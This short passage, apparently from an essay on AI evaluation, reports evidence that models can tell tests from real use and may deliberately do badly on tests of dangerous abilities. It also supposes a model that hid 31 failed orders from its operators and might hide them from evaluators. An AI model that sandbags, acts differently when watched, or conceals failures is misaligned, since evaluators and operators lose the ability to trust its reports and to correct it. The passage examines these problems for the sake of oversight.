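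For an evaluator, the most important difference between a bomb and an AI model is that the model may behave better when it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and that they may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that hid 31 failed orders from its operators might also hide them from an evaluator if it recognized the test. The evaluator would need access to the model's training records and permission to run tests that its builders had not seen. A program manager can refuse both requests unless a superior has already forbidden him to.
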